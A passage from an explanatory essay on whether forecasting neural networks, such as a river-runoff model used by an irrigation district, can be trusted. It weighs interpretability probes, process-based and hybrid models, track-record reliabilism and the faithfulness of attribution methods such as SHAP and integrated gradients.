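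The search can also fail on a system that physicists understand well. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse probes and murky physics*, examined Walrus, a model of fluids and similar systems with 1.3 billion parameters. They tested it on a simple flow in which layers of fluid slide past one another, and looked inside it for patterns that tracked the total amount of swirling. The best match had a correlation of 0.85, which is less impressive given that between 6% and 10% of the 22,528 patterns (the paper gives both figures) also passed the test for significance. Some patterns played similar roles in different simulations at first, but the similarity soon broke down as the flow developed. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald can't tell whether the problem is with Walrus or with their tools.

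| Study | Part of the network examined | What the researchers identified | What they tested by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kratzert and colleagues | Ten memory units, two rivers | Units that follow snow and soil water | Nothing |
| Lees and colleagues | The whole memory | Soil-moisture and snow signals | Nothing |
| MacMillan and Ouellette (GraphCast) | One of 16 layers | Cyclones, sea ice, rainfall belts and others | The cyclone pattern |
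| Cheon (SONNY) | Mainly the final layer | A heatwave and a typhoon pattern | The heatwave pattern |
| Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (Walrus) | One of 40 blocks | Patterns that follow swirling, but not consistently | Nothing |

None of these studies explains how a model produces a complete forecast. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (April 2026) noted that researchers had not yet applied mechanistic interpretability methods extensively to weather models. Fully explaining a river-forecasting network with a few dozen memory units would be more realistic than fully explaining GraphCast, so an agency that wants to call its network mechanistically understood could start with one of that size.

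### Models built from physical processes

Instead of searching a network for a mechanism, an engineer can write one down. A *process-based model* divides the basin into stores, such as snow, soil and groundwater, and keeps an account of each:

storage today = storage yesterday + water in − water out

Each flow has its own rule. For example, the daily outflow from groundwater might be k times the amount stored. If k is 0.1 and the store holds 200 mm, 20 mm flows out that day. A reader can find the parts, what they do and how they fit together.

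Numbers such as k are hard to choose. Kratzert and colleagues point out that much of hydrology takes place underground, where detailed information is rare, so the physical parameters are mostly unknown. Modellers usually adjust them until the simulated flow matches the record, which is much like training a network, but with far fewer parameters.

Hybrid models combine physical rules with machine learning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish hard constraints from soft ones in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*. A hard constraint makes it impossible for the network to break a physical law. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the training error when the network breaks one, but the trained network may still do so.

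The mass-conserving LSTM must conserve water as a hard constraint. Each memory unit holds an amount of water, and precipitation is the only source. Water that leaves a unit must go to another unit, into the river, or into an outlet that stands for evaporation and other losses. Other hybrids keep a process-based model and use a network to set its parameters. In *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning* (2025), an LSTM sets the parameters of HBV, a widely used river model, each within a permitted range.

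These constraints can improve a model in ways that accuracy scores don't measure. González Planet and Juez (2026), in *Interpreting LSTM and MC-LSTM internal states with hydrological physics*, compared an ordinary LSTM with a mass-conserving one in four snow-fed basins in the Pyrenees. The ordinary network's total water volume differed substantially from the observed volume, while the mass-conserving network kept its volumes consistent and simulated the flow at least as well. Some of the mass-conserving network's memory units also followed the snow record, though fairly loosely, with correlations above 0.5.

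A label such as "snow" can still overstate how closely part of a model matches a real process. *Using Machine Learning to Discover Parsimonious and Physically-Interpretable Representations* (2024) interprets one store in a small mass-conserving model as the snowpack, partly because the store releases water only when it holds more than 434 mm. Real snow melts when it warms, whatever its depth, so the store may be only a rough approximation of a snowpack.

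Wang and colleagues found a more serious mismatch in their own model. It divides a mountain watershed in Colorado into grid cells, gives each cell a fast and a slow store of water, and is trained only on river gauge data. It simulated the flow about as well as competing models, and its stores rose and fell much as soil moisture did. But it removed the winter's snow from the system early instead of holding it until spring, when snowmelt produces the watershed's main flood of the year. A conservation law doesn't prevent this error, because the water totals still balance if the model counts the snow as a loss. Wang and colleagues detected it because they had given the stores a physical meaning and compared them with snow data.

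### Where the physics stops in pavement design

Road engineers acknowledge that their models mix physics with curve-fitting by calling the method mechanistic-empirical. To predict fatigue cracking, the mechanistic part of a program typically treats the road as a stack of elastic layers and calculates the strain, or relative stretching, at the bottom of the asphalt as a wheel passes over.

The program then needs to know how many such loads the asphalt can bear. Engineers bend samples in a laboratory until they fail and fit a curve such as

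N = a × (1/ε)ᵇ

where N is the number of loads to failure, ε is the strain, and a and b are fitted constants. If b is 4, a strain 20% higher cuts the life of the asphalt by about half, because 1.2⁴ is roughly 2.

Traffic consists of many different loads, so the program adds up the share of the asphalt's life that each kind uses. Suppose a road will carry a million passes at a strain it could bear four million times, and half a million at a strain it could bear two million times. Each group uses a quarter of the asphalt's life, so the total damage is 0.5. A final curve, fitted to surveys of real roads, converts that number into the percentage of the surface that is cracked.

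The calculation does not model how a crack grows through the asphalt, so the fitted constants have to account for everything between the strain and the visible damage, including the weather, the quality of the construction and the way small cracks join up. The method is therefore more reliable for some changes than for others. An engineer who makes the asphalt thicker can use the physics to calculate how the strain will change, but if the engineer switches to a new kind of binder, the old constants may no longer apply, and nothing in the stress calculation would reveal it.

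### Right for the wrong reasons

The main objection to treating physical models as transparent is that many different models fit the same record. The hydrologist Keith Beven calls this *equifinality* and makes the argument in *A Manifesto for the Equifinality Thesis* (2006). Equifinality resembles the Rashomon set in machine learning, but it applies even when every parameter is named after a physical quantity.

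Suppose the district's gauges record 1,000 mm of precipitation a year. Gauges often miss some snow on windy days, so one version of a process-based model raises the figure by 20%, while the other uses it unchanged. Calibration then gives the two versions different evaporation rates.

| | Precipitation assumed | Share lost | Runoff | Runoff if the share lost rises by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
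| Version 1 | 1,200 mm | 40% | 720 mm | 600 mm |
| Version 2 | 1,000 mm | 28% | 720 mm | 650 mm |

Both versions conserve water and match the river's recorded flow, and a reader could follow every step of either one. In a warmer climate, however, runoff falls by 17% in the first version and by 10% in the second, and the flow record gives no reason to prefer either result.

James Kirchner made a related complaint in *Getting the Right Answers for the Right Reasons* (2006). A model with enough adjustable parameters can match past flows even if its premises are unrealistic, so a good match is weak evidence that its physics is right. Beven responds by keeping all the acceptable models and reporting the range of their forecasts. Kirchner wanted models with fewer adjustable parameters and tests that a wrong model would probably fail. An agency could do both, though a wide range of forecasts is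 harder to explain to growers than a single number.

### What "mechanistic" guarantees

In Craver's terms, a process-based model that has matched only the river's flow describes how the basin might work. Its equations are readable, and if it conserves water it can't predict a flood without a source of water, but the basin may still work differently.

The physical names do give an engineer more ways to find a mistake. A snow store implies a specific amount of snow on a given date, which the engineer can compare with measurements from a snow station. In the example above, a few seasons of evaporation measurements could show which version was closer to the truth. An ordinary network's memory units can't be checked this way until someone fits a probe to them, as Lees did, and even then the probe doesn't show how the network uses the information.

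The grower who asked about the dry soil could therefore get a useful answer from a process-based model, provided that its soil store agreed with soil-moisture sensors in earlier dry years. If the district has only compared the model with river measurements, the soil store could be badly wrong and another error could be offsetting it.

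## The view that tested reliability matters more than transparency

The irrigation district could also leave its network unexplained and show the growers how its past forecasts turned out. People who take this view can agree that the network is a black box, and even that nobody should call it transparent, but they deny that this is a reason not to use it. They care whether its forecasts came close to the river's actual flow in years outside its training data.

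On this view, being evidence-based is different from being transparent. A network with 30 years of close forecasts has evidence behind it even though nobody can follow its calculations, while an untested three-term formula is easy to follow but has no evidence behind it. However, the network's record is evidence only for its forecasts. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a model can predict well and still mislead people about causes.

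### Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Few people think doctors should have withheld either drug until someone could explain it.

Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because people who received the supplements developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than those who did not.

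On this argument, a hospital should choose a diagnostic program by its tested accuracy, because choosing a more readable but less accurate one means missing illnesses it could have caught. The argument is strongest where people know little about causes. Structural engineers understand the relevant causes well enough to calculate them, so it is reasonable to expect them to explain why a bridge will carry its load. River forecasting is in between, since hydrologists know that water is conserved but have few measurements of what happens underground.

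The comparison with medicine is also weak in practice, because a drug trial can include thousands of patients and assign the treatment at random, while the district gets one result a year from a river.

### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but if a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next one will probably be good too.

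Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. Their *computational reliabilism* holds that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if it produces trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for this:

- *Verification and validation*: verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
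- *Robustness analysis*: researchers build several different models and see where they agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individuals and one of whole populations, agreed closely on when it would peak. They differed by 5% to 10% on how many people it would affect.
- *Track record*: programmers keep techniques that have worked and drop those that have failed.
- *Expert knowledge*: specialists judge the assumptions and decide what range of results is believable.

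Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source of trust on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic. Yet they concede that it has to play a larger part than validation in climate science, where data are scarce. This is a problem for anyone with a short river record, because trust then depends most on the weakest source where testing is hardest.

Robustness analysis can also mislead when the models being compared were fitted to the same data. Runoff models A, B and C agree about every past year only because all three fit the same record, and ten networks trained on that record might agree for the same reason. Comparing the network with a process-based model would be a better test.

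*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes computational reliabilism as depending only on an algorithm's tendency to produce trustworthy outputs. Durán (2025) extends the account to machine learning in *Beyond transparency* and requires more than accuracy. His main example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to distinguish criminals from non-criminals in about 1,850 ID photos. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result was not just memorisation.

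Durán still thinks that nobody is justified in believing the network's classifications. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network was not based on what researchers know about either. Durán therefore argues that, in addition to performing well technically, an algorithm should draw on sound scientific knowledge, and a wider community should test and debate it. This brings his position closer to the demand for a mechanism than it first appears. A hydrologist who accepts a runoff network partly because snow and soil moisture are sensible inputs is already using some knowledge of how rivers work.

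### What people want interpretability for

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. People usually want it to help them do something else, such as justify a decision or avoid discrimination, and there may be better ways to do that. Krishnan recommends discussing those goals directly.

Suppose growers on one tributary suspect that the network regularly underestimates their stream's flow, and that they lose more water than their neighbours as a result. The district can compare past forecasts with measured flows on each tributary. This comparison would settle the matter better than a SHAP chart, and much better than a printout of the parameters.

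Other goals, such as correcting a forecast by hand after a wildfire, are hard to meet without some understanding of how the model works. This is consistent with Krishnan's argument, in which interpretability is one possible solution among several. But the argument does imply that anyone who insists on an interpretable model should say what they need it for.

### Manning's equation

Engineers have their own precedent for relying on something they could not explain. To estimate how fast water flows in an open channel, they commonly use Manning's equation:

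V = (1/n) × R^(2/3) × √S

V is the average speed in metres per second and S is the slope. R, the hydraulic radius, is the area of the water's cross-section divided by the length of bed and bank that it touches. The roughness coefficient n comes from a handbook or from measurements. In a canal with R = 1 metre, a drop of one metre per kilometre and n = 0.03, the water moves at about 1.05 metres per second. If weeds raise n to 0.05, it slows to about 0.63.

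Robert Manning was an accountant who taught himself hydraulics after joining Ireland's public works office during the famine. According to Fischenich (2000), in *Robert Manning (A Historical Perspective)*, Manning first averaged the results of seven existing formulas, then fitted an equation of this form to measured flows. He later rejected it because its units did not balance and it required a cube root, which was tedious to calculate by hand. He preferred a more complicated formula that included barometric pressure. Other engineers adopted the simpler formula anyway, and it is still the most widely used.

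*Generalization of the power-law rating curve using hydrodynamic theory* (2020) credits Gioia and Bombardelli (2001) with deriving Manning's equation from a theory of turbulence, about a century after the equation was introduced. Until then, its support came from data. *Turbulent Friction in Rough Pipes and the Energy Spectrum* notes that Manning and another engineer, Strickler, independently reached matching results from different experiments. *Asymptotic turbulent friction in 2D rough-walled flows* (2021) limits the equation to highly turbulent flow, where friction no longer depends on the fluid's viscosity.

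This history is a good argument against forbidding a formula until its physical mechanism is known. It is a weaker defence of black boxes, because Manning's equation has only three inputs, and engineers can work through it by hand and test it on many channels in a single season. Manning himself told younger engineers that using a formula without investigating the facts behind it was "the merest empiricism".

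### Thirty forecasts and a one-in-50-year drought

Suppose the network has made 30 yearly forecasts for years outside its training data, and none was badly wrong. The growers want to know how well it would forecast in a drought so severe that it occurs once in 50 years on average. If each year independently has a 2% chance of such a drought, the chance that none occurred in those 30 years is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

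| Such droughts in 30 years | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| One | 33% |
| Two or more | 12% |

The record therefore probably contains no test of the network in these conditions. The district would need 149 years of forecasts for a 95% chance of including even one such drought, and a single success would prove little. To show with 95% confidence that the network gets at least nine in ten of these droughts right, the district would need 29 successes without a failure, because a network that was right only 90% of the time would have about a 5% chance of such a run (0.9²⁹). At one drought every 50 years, that would take about 1,450 years.

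Average accuracy can hide poor forecasts in a drought even when the record includes one. If the forecast is off by 10% in 29 ordinary years and by 60% in one drought year, the average error is still below 12%.

Thirty good forecasts are better evidence about ordinary years. A network that failed badly one year in ten would have only a 4% chance of producing them, but one that failed badly one year in twenty would have a 21% chance, so the growers can't rule out that failure rate.

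All of these figures depend on a fair test. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, warns that test data can influence a model's design indirectly. If the engineer tried five networks and kept the one that did best over the 30 years, those years no longer provide an independent test.

### When the past stops being a guide

The calculation also assumes that future years will resemble past ones. Scorzato distinguishes statistical errors, whose distribution is known, from systematic ones, such as those caused by a wrong model. A longer record reduces statistical errors, but estimating systematic errors requires further assumptions that nobody can fully test. He concludes that people can't judge a model's reliability from statistics alone, and that judging it requires interpretability. Neural networks make the problem worse because their confidence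 scores can be badly wrong. Image classifiers sometimes mislabel a slightly altered picture with a confidence score above 99%.

In 2021, California's Department of Water Resources forecast runoff with a statistical equation based on precipitation, snow and past runoff. According to the California State Auditor's *Department of Water Resources* (2023), the February forecasts were at least twice the actual runoff in most of the watersheds the department covered. Their average error exceeded 100%, compared with about 20% to 50% in the previous four years. For the Sacramento and San Joaquin regions together, the April forecast was 5.7 million acre-feet, but only 3.5 million arrived. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land one foot deep.) The El Dorado Irrigation District's director of operations estimated that, because of the April error, the district had to let 925 acre-feet flow past that it could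 have stored.

A department manager explained that hot, dry weather and wildfires in 2020 had dried out the ground, which then absorbed much of the meltwater. A federal forecasting centre whose model tracked soil moisture also overestimated the runoff, but it lowered its forecasts much sooner. When the department asked why the two sets of forecasts differed, the centre's staff pointed to the dry soil. The department then struggled to adjust its own equation, because the equation had no term for soil moisture.

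This case only partly supports Scorzato. The equation that failed was readable rather than a black box, but that did not prevent the error. Knowledge of the physical mechanism did help explain the error. However, the Turlock Irrigation District, whose model also used climate-related data, did not consistently forecast more accurately than the state.

Another problem is equifinality, which means that models with different structures can produce the same outputs. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* argues that even a perfect match between a model's outputs and the real ones would not show that the model has the right structure. Someone who cares only about reliability can ignore this if the match is permanent, but even after 30 years of good forecasts, nobody knows whether it is.

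### Limits on use, monitoring and forecast ranges

Reliabilists can reply that they never claimed a model would work everywhere. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only in some settings. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which reportedly gave accurate cancer diagnoses in the United States but often disagreed with local doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

A model's tested reliability can be limited to the question it was tested on, as well as the place. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a neural network that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. The network could correctly predict who would die under normal care, but patients might die if a hospital used it to decide who could go without intensive care.

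An irrigation district could set its own limits by using the network only when this year's readings resemble those of past years. It would have to check combinations of readings as well as single ones, because in the warm, wet winter for which runoff models A and C disagree, the snow and precipitation might each look normal on their own. Under this rule, the district would lose its forecast in the unusual years when it most needs one. It would also miss a change in something that isn't an input to the model, as happened with soil moisture in California.

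Grote takes a middle position in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that a medical model's opacity is a problem to the extent that it threatens the model's ability to work in new settings or its usefulness to doctors. On this view, understanding a river model would be most valuable near the edge of its tested range.

Monitoring can reveal a problem that the original tests missed. California's water department reported in 2018 that its forecast errors had grown in most basins since 1997, but the California State Auditor found that the department had no formal process for evaluating its forecasts. The auditor recommended yearly public checks, including whether the actual runoff fell within the forecast range. The department disagreed with most of the findings and denied that it had been slow to account for climate change.

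Such checks work slowly for a single river. If an 80% range is correct, the flow should fall outside it one year in five. Even if it fell outside in three of the next five years, the district might hesitate to blame the network, because a correct range would produce at least that many misses about 6% of the time. Pooling many rivers would help, but neighbouring rivers share the same weather, so each adds less evidence than an independent river would.

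With a forecast range, growers know not to plan around a single number, but a range calculated from past errors can be too narrow once conditions change. In April 2021, even the bottom of California's range for the two regions was 385,000 acre-feet too high. The district should therefore also keep some water in reserve, following the engineering practice of not depending on any single safeguard, known as defence in depth.

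### When people want reasons

A good track record gives a grower some reason to expect that this year's forecast will be about right, but it doesn't explain why the forecast is low or show whether this is a year in which the network fails. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that for an algorithm's decision to be fair and contestable, people need to understand why it is correct, but don't need access to the algorithm's inner workings. An error rate doesn't meet that standard, because it doesn't show why a particular forecast is correct.

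The district can still use the record to answer some specific objections. For the grower who asked about dry soil, it could look up the six driest autumns and report how accurate the forecasts were. If the network overestimated the flow in five of those years, the grower has a good case for a lower forecast. If it was close in all six, it probably handles dry soil well enough, although six years is a small sample and this year may be drier.

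Some of the explanations people want have little to do with the model. The California State Auditor also found that the water department had released more water from its reservoirs in some months of 2021 than certain flow standards required, and that it lacked records to explain why. Examining the forecasting equation would not have explained those releases. In the irrigation district, a one-third cut also depends on how much water the board keeps in reserve and whose contracts it honours first. The board can explain those choices to the growers even if nobody knows how the network produces its forecasts.

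## Do attributions report correctly what the model computes?

Suppose the irrigation engineer's chart gives snow a share of +20. If the software calculated it correctly, that number is right under the method's rule for dividing the forecast among the inputs. Most readers also conclude that a little more snow would have raised the forecast further, or that the network does not use any input whose bar is close to zero. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the model computes, and the debate about it is largely about whether such conclusions are justified.

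### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a person can conclude from an attribution alone. Its main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its shares add up to the whole difference from the baseline, which is the efficiency condition. *Linear* here means that when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the share it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

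The theorem concerns questions about the model's behaviour near the present case. The engineer varies one input within a small range around its current value, holds the others fixed, and asks whether the forecast rises or falls, or whether it responds at all. The theorem also requires that, whatever the forecast does inside that range, the class of possible models includes ones that continue it outside the range in almost any direction, using straight-line pieces. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

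Three models that use only snow show how the proof works. As before, s is snow in standard deviations above average, the baseline is an average year (s = 0), and this year s = 1. Each model is linear between the points in the table. Because snow is the only input, SHAP and integrated gradients both attribute to it the whole difference between this year's forecast and the baseline forecast.

| Model | s = 0 (baseline) | s = 0.8 | s = 1 (this year) | s = 1.1 | Attribution to snow |
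|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 100 | 116 | 120 | 122 | +20 |
| F | 100 | 130 | 120 | 115 | +20 |
| G | 120 | 116 | 120 | 122 | 0 |

Snow has the same attribution in models E and F, but slightly more snow raises E's forecast and lowers F's. E and G behave identically around this year's reading, yet snow's attribution in G is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any attribution and any behaviour near the present case, a rich enough class of models contains a model with both.

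In this theorem, "no better than guessing" is defined by two success rates. Suppose the engineer reads charts by a rule such as "a positive bar means that more snow raises the forecast". The first rate is the rule's success rate on the rising model it handles worst, and the second is its success rate on the falling model it handles worst. Tossing a coin gives 50% on each, and always answering "rising" gives 100% and 0%, so the two rates add up to 100% in both cases. The theorem shows that no rule based only on the attribution can exceed that total.

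This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often a rule fails on the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues measured this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each dataset. They moved one input by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution had predicted the network's response. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

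Part of this failure probably arises because the test used the size and sign of the share to predict whether the output would rise. In a dry year, snow's share in runoff model A is −20 because snow is below average, although more snow would raise the forecast. An engineer who knew that the model was linear could divide −20 by the departure from average, −1, to get the correct slope of 20. Integrated gradients generally did better in the experiments when the baseline set each input to its minimum instead of its mean. This fits the explanation, because no input can then fall below the baseline.

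SHAP values still carry information, though people sometimes take the theorem to mean that they don't. The share correctly describes the comparison with the baseline, and for a linear model it determines the local behaviour exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a reader who knows only that the model is some neural network can't infer the slope from the share. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe this result as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and the problem is what people infer from it.

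### What a reader must already know about the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask when an explanation adds anything to the prediction it explains. They start with all the models a person considers possible. The prediction rules out models that would have given a different output, and the explanation rules out those that would have received a different explanation. They call the explanation *informative* if the remaining models are, as a set, less able to fit random labels than before the explanation, so an explanation can rule out a few models and still be uninformative.

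Whether an explanation passes depends on what the person knew beforehand.

| Explanation | Not informative if the reader knows only that | Informative if the reader also knows |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | The model is a decision tree | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Gradient | The model is smooth | Limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| Gradient | The model is smooth and its slope is limited | A region around the case where the explanation changes only slowly |

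SHAP fails for trees of unlimited depth because a case's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one reading with that case. A deep enough tree can produce the required outputs for those cases and still produce almost any outputs for the others.

Günther and colleagues conclude that, for complex models, popular explanations provide no "tangible information whatsoever" about the function, which is too strong outside their technical definition. Their negative result also covers additive models whose curves are deep trees, but for such a model SHAP gives the exact height of the snow curve at this year's reading, relative to the curve's average. It does not give the height at a slightly different reading, because the curve may jump in between.

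The positive results are also weaker than they sound, because an explanation counts as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set by even a tiny amount. Günther and colleagues leave measuring how much information an explanation carries to future work. Still, the practical advice is easy to follow, since a developer who publishes a SHAP chart for a tree model can also publish the depth limit.

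### Checking whether the explanation depends on the model

One way to test an attribution method is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps for image classifiers this way. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however much of the network was random, so they can't show what the network learned. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their maps changed.

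Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, the map still showed the outline of a bird. But the positive and negative values were scrambled, and their correlation with the original signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone who only looked at the picture would have missed this. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and retrained the networks until they had memorised the shuffled labels. The maps changed but still looked plausible.

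*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* depend on the task. Its experiments used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, a guided method that had failed the original test passed. A failure can therefore result from simple images as well as from a bad method, because a photograph of one bird contains little else to highlight.

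A bar chart could mislead in the same way. Integrated gradients gives more weight to readings far from the baseline, so in a year of record-low snow, snow could get a long bar for many different networks, including a random one. A long bar for snow in such a year is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about it.

### When two methods disagree

When two methods rank the inputs differently, at least one of them may be wrong. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that such disagreement is common. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had encountered it in their work. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and eight models. For a neural network trained on criminal-justice records with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for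 multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse on text. On images divided into segments, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

On the criminal-justice data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the case. Integrated gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input, but these two methods disagreed with the first pair. The pairs may disagree because the first measures how the output responds to a small change, while the second measures a contribution relative to a baseline, so both could be correct. The main problem is that users often don't know which of these they want to measure. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite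 method, or said they had no way to decide.

Agreement is not proof of accuracy either, because methods that share an assumption can share its errors.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

To measure errors in attributions directly, researchers need a model whose correct attribution they already know. *XAI-Units* (Lee, 2025) presents a benchmark of models with known internal workings, each designed to show one kind of behaviour, such as an interaction or a sudden jump. Programmers test software similarly, by running small pieces on problems with known answers.

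Most benchmarks instead train a model on artificial data and compare its attributions with the formula that generated the data. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) did this with neural networks on three classification tasks. Each task had 20 inputs, of which only five or six mattered. The table shows how well three methods ranked the inputs (1 is a perfect match) and how much credit they gave to irrelevant ones.

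| Method | Linear task | Nonlinear task | Interaction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.64 (16% to irrelevant inputs) | 0.51 (41%) | 0.47 (50%) |
| LIME | 0.70 (17%) | 0.36 (62%) | 0.23 (63%) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 (25%) | 0.40 (45%) | 0.43 (53%) |

All three methods did worse when the task was not linear, and LIME deteriorated most, as expected of a method that fits a straight line. Katakam's own method had the best ranking score on all three tasks, but Katakam also designed the benchmark, so this result deserves some caution.

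The scores probably exaggerate the errors. In the linear task, 15 of the 20 inputs tie at zero in the correct answer, so a method that ranked the other five perfectly but gave these 15 tiny, unequal shares could score only about 0.76. In the two harder tasks, the networks reached 100% training accuracy even though some labels were wrong by design, so they must have memorised those labels, possibly using irrelevant inputs. If so, an attribution that credits an irrelevant input may describe the network correctly even though it doesn't match the formula behind the data.

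The same caveat applies to the simulation by Cickovic and Serafino. They generated 50,000 rows of data with 50 inputs and a linear outcome, fitted four kinds of model, and applied SHAP, LIME and two other methods, repeating the process 500 times. When the inputs were independent, the rankings matched the true coefficients almost perfectly. When the inputs were mildly correlated, with a median correlation of about 0.2, typical agreement fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. A model can predict well from correlated inputs while relying on the wrong ones, so some of these errors may come from the models rather than the attribution methods. The simulation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about whether attributions identify the inputs a network uses, but it is more worrying for an engineer who wants to know what drives the river.

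Tests on real data can avoid this problem by checking an attribution against the model's own behaviour. In a *deletion test*, the researcher removes inputs in order of their attributed importance and measures how fast the forecast changes. An *insertion test* starts with no inputs and adds them back. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applied both tests to 30 series of grocery sales. Its attributions clearly beat a random order on both, but the advantage in the deletion test varied between series by about as much as its average size. A random order is also easy to beat, so an engineer would learn more by comparing SHAP with a cruder ranking, such as one based on how unusual each reading is.

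Attribution is also harder for forecasts from long series. A full attribution for the groundwater network has 240 numbers, one for each input at each time step. *TempShap* (2026) cites evidence that some methods confuse which input mattered with when it mattered. Adding up each input's shares over time makes a readable chart, but rain would get a bar of zero if early rain raised the forecast by 8 and late rain lowered it by 8. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that no flat list of scores can faithfully explain how a time-series model behaves overall.

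### Small changes and correlated inputs

An attribution that changes greatly when a reading changes slightly is hard to use, since every sensor has some error. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes that small, realistic changes to the inputs can greatly shift Shapley values. In tree models, small changes to the training data can also alter the trees.

An attribution can be unstable and still be correct. Suppose a decision tree forecasts a runoff of 75 if the snowpack is below 70% of average and 95 otherwise. A reading of 69% gives snow a much lower share than a reading of 71%, and both shares are correct. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that, in general, SHAP values are stable only if the model is. In its example, age had shares with opposite signs for people of almost the same age, so it advises looking at many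 cases before drawing conclusions from one.

An engineer can locate the problem by comparing the change in the attribution with the change in the forecast. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes one measure that makes this comparison and another that uses the change in the inputs instead. If the attribution changes a lot while the forecast hardly changes, the feature ranking is not reliable enough to repeat to a grower.

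Retraining the model is a harder test of attributions. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, trained XGBoost on 100 random resamples of artificial mechanical-failure data from earlier work and checked how consistently each attribution method picked the same six inputs. XGBoost classified the cases almost perfectly. With the more plentiful data, average SHAP values scored 0.69 for consistency, where a score above 0.75 counts as excellent, and they rarely identified the right six. Two Shapley methods designed to describe a whole dataset scored 0.81 and 0.83 and usually found all six. An engineer who wants to know which inputs matter in general would probably do better with one of these two methods than with average SHAP values.

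*Signal or noise?* compares neural networks trained to classify heart traces on the same data but from different random starting points. They all performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The paper treats this as a failing of the attribution methods, arguing that equivalent models should receive similar explanations. But equally accurate networks can compute different things, as runoff models A, B and C do, and in that case their attributions should differ.

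Correlated inputs make these problems worse. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) found that they destabilise SHAP explanations of models that add trees one after another, and that training a single larger model amplified the problem. Correlation also makes the treatment of missing inputs matter more. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compared how inputs ranked under independent and conditional treatment. About 90% of pairs of inputs kept their order on insurance data, but only about three-quarters did on California house prices, where latitude and longitude are strongly correlated. Neither ranking is an error, so the study recommends reporting both when inputs are strongly correlated. Recent releases of TreeSHAP use the independent treatment by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

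All these problems can arise when everyone is honest, but Günther and colleagues note that a developer who wants to mislead can also manipulate attributions.

### Running the model instead

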